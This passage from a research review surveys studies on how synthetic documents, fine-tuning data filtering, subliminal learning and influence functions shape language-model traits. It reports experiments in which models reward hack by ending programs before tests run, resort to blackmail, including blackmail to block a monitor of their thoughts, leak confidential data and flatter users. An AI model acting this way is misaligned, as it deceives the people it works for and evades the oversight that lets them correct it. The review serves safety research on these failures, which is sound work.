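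Even this gain came partly from demonstrations in the documents. About half of the charter documents worked through a specific case, naming the crews and the correct choice. In a trial with a 12-billion-parameter model and neutral fine-tuning examples, the full set of documents raised charter-following from 22% to 65%, while a set of the same size that only described the rules raised it to 37%. This result weakens the hope that documents can teach behaviour nobody can demonstrate.

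A second experiment, with an invented programming language called Python 4, had a worse result, because fine-tuning on some of the language's rules weakened the others. The documents described eight rules, including one that requires writing "AND" in capitals, and the fine-tuning examples used only four of them. The largest model applied the other four rules in 75% of the problems that called for them before fine-tuning, and in 50% after 1,024 examples. When the models didn't apply a rule, they usually solved the problem another way, for example by multiplying two tables of numbers with loops instead of the language's own operator.

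The documents also had less effect with reinforcement learning than with fine-tuning on examples. For models that answered without written reasoning, Baines and colleagues report an effect of 8% with reinforcement learning and 34% with fine-tuning, although their results table shows a difference of only 20 points for fine-tuning (40% charter-following with the documents and 20% without). The rewards favoured neither motive, so they can't have directly taught the model to prefer profit. Perhaps it learned to prefer profit because comparing prices is easier than applying seven rules. When the models could reason in writing, most of the documents' moderate effect remained.

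### Documents that contradict what a model already knows

Real principles often have to compete with what a model learned in pre-training, unlike an invented shipping charter, which no web text supports or contradicts. For example, models seem to learn from ordinary text that AI systems which reward hack are bad in other ways too. In *Shallow Beliefs*, researchers tried to make reward hacking seem acceptable by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) that describe it as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws.

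Reinforcement learning then taught the model to cheat on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. The model could pass these tests by, for instance, ending the program before any of them ran.

The documents made the resulting misalignment worse. After the models learned to hack, misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in the four runs with documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 in the five runs without. Even before reinforcement learning, the model trained on the documents did worse on a test where it could use blackmail to block a system for monitoring its thoughts. The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened the link between hacking and misalignment instead of breaking it as intended. One of the approving prompts, which prevents the misalignment in an ordinary model, also became unreliable in the model trained on the documents.

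The researchers then used the same method to create a new link. They generated 19,000 documents describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After learning to hack, a model trained on these documents gave many more consequence-based answers to ethical questions. Neither the documents nor the hacking had this effect alone. The researchers conclude that documents at this scale can create new associations but do not easily override existing ones.

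This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only two cases, both in one model. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* gives it partial support, because the new token in its documents had no earlier associations to overcome. In a 120-billion-parameter model later trained on harmful advice, the method reduced broad misalignment from 41% to 17%. But it did not work reliably in models of 30 and 550 billion parameters from the same family, and a suitable prompt during training did about as well or better.

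### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes down to what the later training taught.

| Experiment | Later training | Effect of the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, agentic misalignment | Examples that follow the spec | Large improvement |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Rewards for harmless behaviour | Improvement persisted |
| Baines and colleagues, ships | Examples that fit either motive | Documents decided the motive |
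| Baines and colleagues, ships | The same, with 2% favouring the other motive | Mostly lost |
| *Shallow Beliefs* | Rewards for cheating | More misalignment |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | Unrelated instructions | Advantage disappeared |

In the first five rows, documents helped when later training agreed with them or was neutral, and failed when it conflicted with them, so the positive and negative findings are largely compatible. The documents influence how later training affects a model, but can't replace good training. Their value to a developer therefore depends on how often its real post-training rewards the wrong behaviour, which outsiders can't measure.

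The content of the documents may explain some of the remaining differences. Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation and then tested for it, so they had trained their model on arguments about almost exactly the choice in the test. OpenAI's experiment found little benefit outside the original dilemmas, but it used stories about aligned AI without any spec and included no safety training afterwards.

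The experiment on compassion for animals doesn't fit the pattern, because unrelated instructions shouldn't pull a model away from caring about animals. Immediately after training, the model trained on documents scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for one trained on questions and answers about animals. After training on 5,000 unrelated examples, both scored about 52%. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest this happened because they added the documents after the model had already been trained as an assistant. But in another of their experiments they started from a base model, and ordinary fine-tuning still greatly reduced the scores. A more likely reason is that they used only about 5 million tokens of documents, while Li and colleagues used 41 million and Anthropic used hundreds of millions.

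It is also unclear why documents helped with undemonstrated rules in the shipping world, while fine-tuning weakened such rules in Python 4. Perhaps a programmer can ignore an unfamiliar rule and still solve the problem, whereas a dispatcher who ignores a rule picks the wrong crew. But the shipping models were not tested on the undemonstrated rules in a way that would check this explanation.

The experiments also give conflicting evidence on whether a model's stated values predict its behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found that models which knew the constitution better were less likely to resort to blackmail. The shipping models and those in *Shallow Beliefs* expressed the intended values but acted against them. Google DeepMind's early models could list the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Knowing the spec may be necessary for good behaviour but predict it only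 if later training doesn't work against it. If so, asking a model about its values would be least informative when its training has gone wrong, and developers would have to test what the model does.

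## Why deleting examples of a trait may not remove it

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reported that deleting examples of an unwanted trait from the training data often works surprisingly badly. The study filtered data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a part of post-training in which a model trains on example answers, and didn't test filters on pre-training data. The answers also came from a handful of other models, whereas web text has millions of authors. The study can therefore show how a trait survives the deletion of its examples, but not how often this happens in pre-training.

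An earlier Google DeepMind post, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, gave the company a practical reason to study supervised fine-tuning. The post compared the finished Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. Their scores on tests of misalignment, refusals and cheating were very similar, so later reinforcement learning seems to have had little effect on these traits. The team doesn't claim this for other model families.

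### Three traits of Gemini

The filtering study looked at three traits. One was negative emotion, which a judging model scored from 0 to 10 when a user repeatedly told Gemini it was wrong. Another was confusion about the date, measured by how often Gemini doubted that it was 2026 when asked to summarise documents from that year. The third was blackmail, measured by how often Gemini resorted to it in a modified version of Anthropic's contrived test.

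To trace these traits, the team took 10,000 prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model without them. It trained the pre-trained Gemini 3 Flash on these prompts several times, each time with answers from a different teacher model. The teachers were Gemini 3.1 Pro, two Chinese models (Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1), and the models that wrote Olmo's original answers.

Blackmail and date confusion persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when the other models did. Negative emotion depended little on which model wrote the answers, but it fell when the team switched from Gemini's usual prompts to Olmo's.

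The team then replaced Gemini's answers with Olmo's on only the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and this removed the date confusion. Doing the same on only the 540 prompts where an answer involved role-play removed the blackmail. Deleting these prompts instead had almost no effect on either trait.

*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (2026) repeated the blackmail experiment with open models. The teacher was Google's Gemma 4 31B, which resorted to blackmail nearly every time, and the student was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super.

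| Fine-tuning data | Blackmail rate of the student |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7% |
| Gemma's answers to 20,000 prompts | 25.8% |
| The same, without the 844 role-play prompts | 26.2% |
| The same, with the role-play answers rewritten by a third model | 8.7% |

A likely reason for the difference is that a replacement answer shows the student another way to behave, while a deletion leaves it to generalise from the teacher's other answers. As Google DeepMind points out, replacement also changes the data more than deletion does, so the two aren't perfectly comparable. The effect also isn't universal, since two smaller students didn't pick up blackmail from Gemma at all, at least one of them probably because it was too weak to follow the scenario.

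### Seven explanations

Google DeepMind considered seven reasons why a filter might fail. The table shows what it found for blackmail and date confusion.

| Explanation | Finding |
|---|---|
| Pre-training fixed the trait, and no fine-tuning data would change it | Unlikely, since other teachers' answers removed it |
| The prompts don't cover the situation, so the model falls back on pre-training | Unlikely, since the same prompts gave different results |
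| Something about the prompts themselves causes the trait | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| The model learned a Gemini character in pre-training, and fine-tuning tells it to play that character | Simple versions are unlikely, since the three traits behaved differently |
| Subliminal learning: the answers carry the trait in a form unrelated to their content | Some evidence against it |
| The fine-tuning data as a whole suggests a character that would have the trait | Undecided |
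| The filter misses very mild examples | Undecided |

For negative emotion, the prompts and the pre-trained model both remain possible causes.

The open replication tested two of these explanations. To check whether a character learned in pre-training was responsible, it deleted every answer that mentioned Gemma, Google or related names. The student stopped identifying itself as Gemma but expressed just as much negative emotion. To check whether the filter was missing mild examples, it deleted every answer that any of several judging runs had flagged. This raised the number of deleted answers from 1,011 to 1,988 out of 20,000, but the average emotion score fell only from 0.68 to 0.63. If mild examples are responsible, they are too mild for these judges to detect.

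The replication also found a trait with almost no visible examples to delete. When asked about subjects that the Chinese government censors, its teacher, Qwen3.5 9B, denied about 44% of the documented facts. A Llama model trained on Qwen's answers to general prompts denied about 35%, up from about 1% before training. A filter for sensitive Chinese subjects had found only four relevant answers out of 20,000. Adding 660 prompts about China with honest answers from another model worked far better than deleting bad data, and lowered the rate to about 5%.

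### Traits that were there before fine-tuning

A filter also can't remove a trait that the model acquired at an earlier stage. Rosser, Lee and colleagues, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), tested filters on seven behaviours of Olmo 3, such as using bold type, leaning liberal and telling users that their feelings are valid. They fine-tuned the mid-trained model on about 25,000 examples, then deleted the 10% or 25% that seemed most responsible for each behaviour and trained again. For most behaviours, this worked no better than deleting the same number at random.

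Only about 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet deleting a targeted 10% of the examples didn't make the model use such phrases less. Removing all the bold type from the training answers didn't reduce bold type in the model's answers. Training only on programming problems still produced a liberal lean and a habit of presenting both sides. Refusing harmful requests was the exception, since it didn't appear after training on programming alone and targeted filtering reduced it.

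Rosser and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned most of these behaviours in mid-training, which included conversations and worked reasoning, and that fine-tuning only brought them out. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from a version of the model that hadn't been through mid-training. This supports curating data at the stage where a model first learns a trait, although the experiment was small and used a low-compute form of fine-tuning that produced usable answers only about half the time. Two researchers on the Gemini study also supervised this one, so the studies aren't fully independent.

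A separate experiment suggests that how a model generates an example can matter more than the bad action in it. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 invented records of an AI agent at work, some of which included harmful steps such as shutting down another agent's process. This training raised the model's rate of leaking confidential information in a test from 4.6% to 24.9%. When every harmful step was deleted from the records before training, the rate was still 24.6%. Training on records that a model had written as harmless from the start raised it to only 15.5%. The test used a single scenario, so the exact figures might not hold elsewhere, but the pattern could help explain why Anthropic gained so little from filtered examples of good conduct.

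### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program deletes any answer that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers. The researchers then fine-tune a student model, without the instruction, on the remaining lists and ask for its favourite animal. The student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

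In the original work on subliminal learning, a student model picked up a trait from numbers written by a teacher model with that trait, but only when both were built from the same starting model. In theory, if two models start with the same parameters, training one to imitate any output of the other moves its parameters towards the other's. The teacher's numbers differ slightly from those a model without the trait would write, and a student with the same starting parameters can pick up the trait by learning to reproduce those differences. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), most of the effect comes from a few tokens at which teachers with different traits would have made different predictions.

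Sharing the teacher's base model no longer seems necessary for a student to pick up the teacher's preference, but it makes a very large difference. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) tested small base models that differed in their starting parameters, the order of their training data, or both. In the Pythia family, when students shared the teacher's base model, 97% of them ended up with a stronger preference than any comparison student. When both the starting parameters and the data order differed, 19% did. The median increase among these students was 35.3 percentage points in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

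This weakens one of Google DeepMind's two arguments against subliminal learning, which was that Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different parameters. The other argument still holds. Students didn't simply copy their teachers' scores, since they showed less date confusion than their teachers but more blackmail.

Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of a small add-on, and that it weakened or disappeared when the test instructions differed from the training instructions. Tang and colleagues, however, found the effect when they trained all the parameters of a small Pythia model. The disagreement matters for pre-training because pre-training always adjusts all of a model's parameters.

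### What this could mean for pre-training text

No one has tested subliminal learning in a full pre-training run, so its relevance there is inferred. Many of the methods for improving pre-training data add text written by models, including rewritten web pages, refusals, reflections and stories about AI. A filter that judges this text by its topic could miss traits of the model that wrote it. Tang and colleagues found that in Pythia, lists that copied only how often the teacher used each number, and not the order, still passed on between 40% and 92% of the preference, though a reader would see nothing wrong with the lists.

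The risk is probably small early in pre-training. A new model's random starting parameters are unlikely to match those of the model that wrote the text, and text from any one source makes up a small share of the training data. In the Pythia experiments with numbers, transfer was weak until late in pre-training and then rose sharply. The risk should be greater in mid-training, especially if a developer trains a base model on text written by a finished version of the same model.

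The Gemini study suggests a more ordinary risk, which doesn't depend on shared parameters. If one model writes much of the training text, its habits may show faintly in all of it, and deleting the clearest examples will leave the rest. A developer should therefore choose that model for its behaviour as well as filter what it writes. Dixit found some support for this. With the same tasks and instructions, harmless records written by Gemini 2.5 Flash led to a leaking rate of 15.5%, compared with 11.0% for records written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

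### Tracing a behaviour to its data

People find it hard to predict what a dataset will teach a model by reading it. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's finding that a dataset about business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. They built thousands of ordinary-looking datasets with unexpected effects and asked machine-learning researchers to identify the effects of 64 of them. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A leading language model was right in 86%.

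The classifiers that developers use as filters also judge text by what it says. The alternative is to estimate what each document does to the model. An influence function estimates how a model's behaviour would change if developers removed one document and trained again. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula. For a training document *z* and an example *q* of the behaviour, the influence is

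∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

*L* is the loss, and ∇*L*(*z*) and ∇*L*(*q*) are its gradients for the document *z* and the behaviour *q*, which show how changing each parameter affects the loss. *H* describes how the loss curves as the parameters change, and dividing by it corrects for some parameters being much easier to move than others. The score is high if the parameter changes that help the model predict the document also make the behaviour more likely.

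Suppose a model has two parameters and the correction makes no difference. If the gradient for the behaviour is (3, 1) and the gradient for a document is (2, 0), the document's influence is 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6. A second document with the gradient (−1, 3) has an influence of 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. It changes the model more than the first document does, but the change doesn't affect this behaviour.

The formula assumes that training has reached a point where any small change to the model's weights would increase the loss, which is rarely true of language models. *H* is also far too large to calculate exactly, so researchers approximate it. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly across several tasks.

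In a more controlled test, Sindlinger and colleagues removed all sentences with a certain grammatical feature or fact from the training text, then trained a second model to confirm that the first had learned it from those sentences. They then checked whether influence functions would pick out the same sentences. The highest-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but many didn't contain the feature or fact itself. Their high scores may still be correct, since models can learn from indirect evidence, but this makes the results hard to check by reading the sentences.

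Rosser and colleagues tested influence functions on a dataset in which they knew which examples were bad. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model broadly misaligned, with 6,000 harmless conversations, then compared ways of choosing half of the examples to delete. Influence functions caught 70.8% of the bad examples and cut the rate of misaligned answers from 18.7% to 12.2%, hardly better than the 13.9% after random deletion. A language model that read the examples caught 97.3% and cut the rate to zero, so reading the data works better when the bad examples are easy to recognise.

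### Predicting what preference data will teach

In June 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues), which describes a method for use before training. The researchers applied it to Dolci, an open collection of about 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers used to train Olmo models. They ran both answers in each pair through a model and used a sparse autoencoder to list the concepts active in each. If a concept is more active in the better answers, training should make the model express it more.

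For concepts measured across the whole dataset, these predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes (*R*² = 0.9). For concepts tied to a particular kind of prompt, they accounted for only 58%. Such prompts often made up about 0.1% of the data.

The method revealed that some preferred answers complied with harmful requests that had a fictional setting, and training on the dataset did make models comply with harmful requests more often. The training also taught a model to invent web links on sensitive subjects and to flatter users who asked nonsensical physics questions. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, which advertises a product based on the method, also reports that one group of preferred answers consisted of stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

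Fixing these problems was harder than finding them. Changing the training reward fairly consistently restored the model's refusals of harmful requests. But the team reliably reduced only one of the four behaviours tied to particular prompts, the invented links. After the team deleted the examples of the strange fan fiction, training still made the model more willing to write it. The team then found a much larger group of such stories in the data from an earlier stage of fine-tuning.

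Filtering the data for one training stage can stop that stage from adding to a trait, but the model keeps what it learned before. This may be why Rosser and colleagues couldn't get rid of bold type by filtering, whereas Bhalla and colleagues could largely undo the increase that preference training caused.

### Why this is hard for a whole pre-training corpus

Goodfire's method compares a preferred answer with a rejected one, but web pages don't come in such pairs. Goodfire built a version for unpaired fine-tuning data but didn't report how accurate its predictions were. The method also needs a model that has already learned the concepts in the data, which a model at the start of pre-training hasn't. A developer could use an older model instead, but nobody has shown that its concepts would predict what a new model learns from trillions of tokens. Predictions were also least accurate for rare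 concepts, and many dangerous subjects make up less than 0.1% of web text.

Influence functions don't need pairs, but they need a gradient for every document, which takes roughly as much computation as training on the documents once. To save computation, Sindlinger and colleagues scored samples of about 5 million sentences. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched a full corpus of over 160 billion tokens, using a model with 8 billion parameters. Current models train on more than a hundred times as much text. The 2024 method was better than a simple keyword search at finding passages that affect the model's answer, but worse at finding passages that state a given fact.

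A developer can calculate these scores only after training a model, and can confirm them only by training another. The unwanted behaviours may also appear only after post-training. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends the method to trace a fine-tuned model's answers back to its pre-training text, and demonstrates this on a model with about 3 billion parameters.

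Many documents may teach the same thing, and more computing power wouldn't solve that problem. If 10,000 documents encourage a habit and any 1,000 of them are enough to teach it, removing one changes nothing, so each gets a score near zero. Google DeepMind gives this as a reason for replacing large groups of answers instead of scoring them one at a time. *TiKMiX* (2025) scores each category of pre-training text as a whole, which also takes much less computing power. This can help a developer decide how much of each category to include, but a category is far too broad to delete because of one bad habit.
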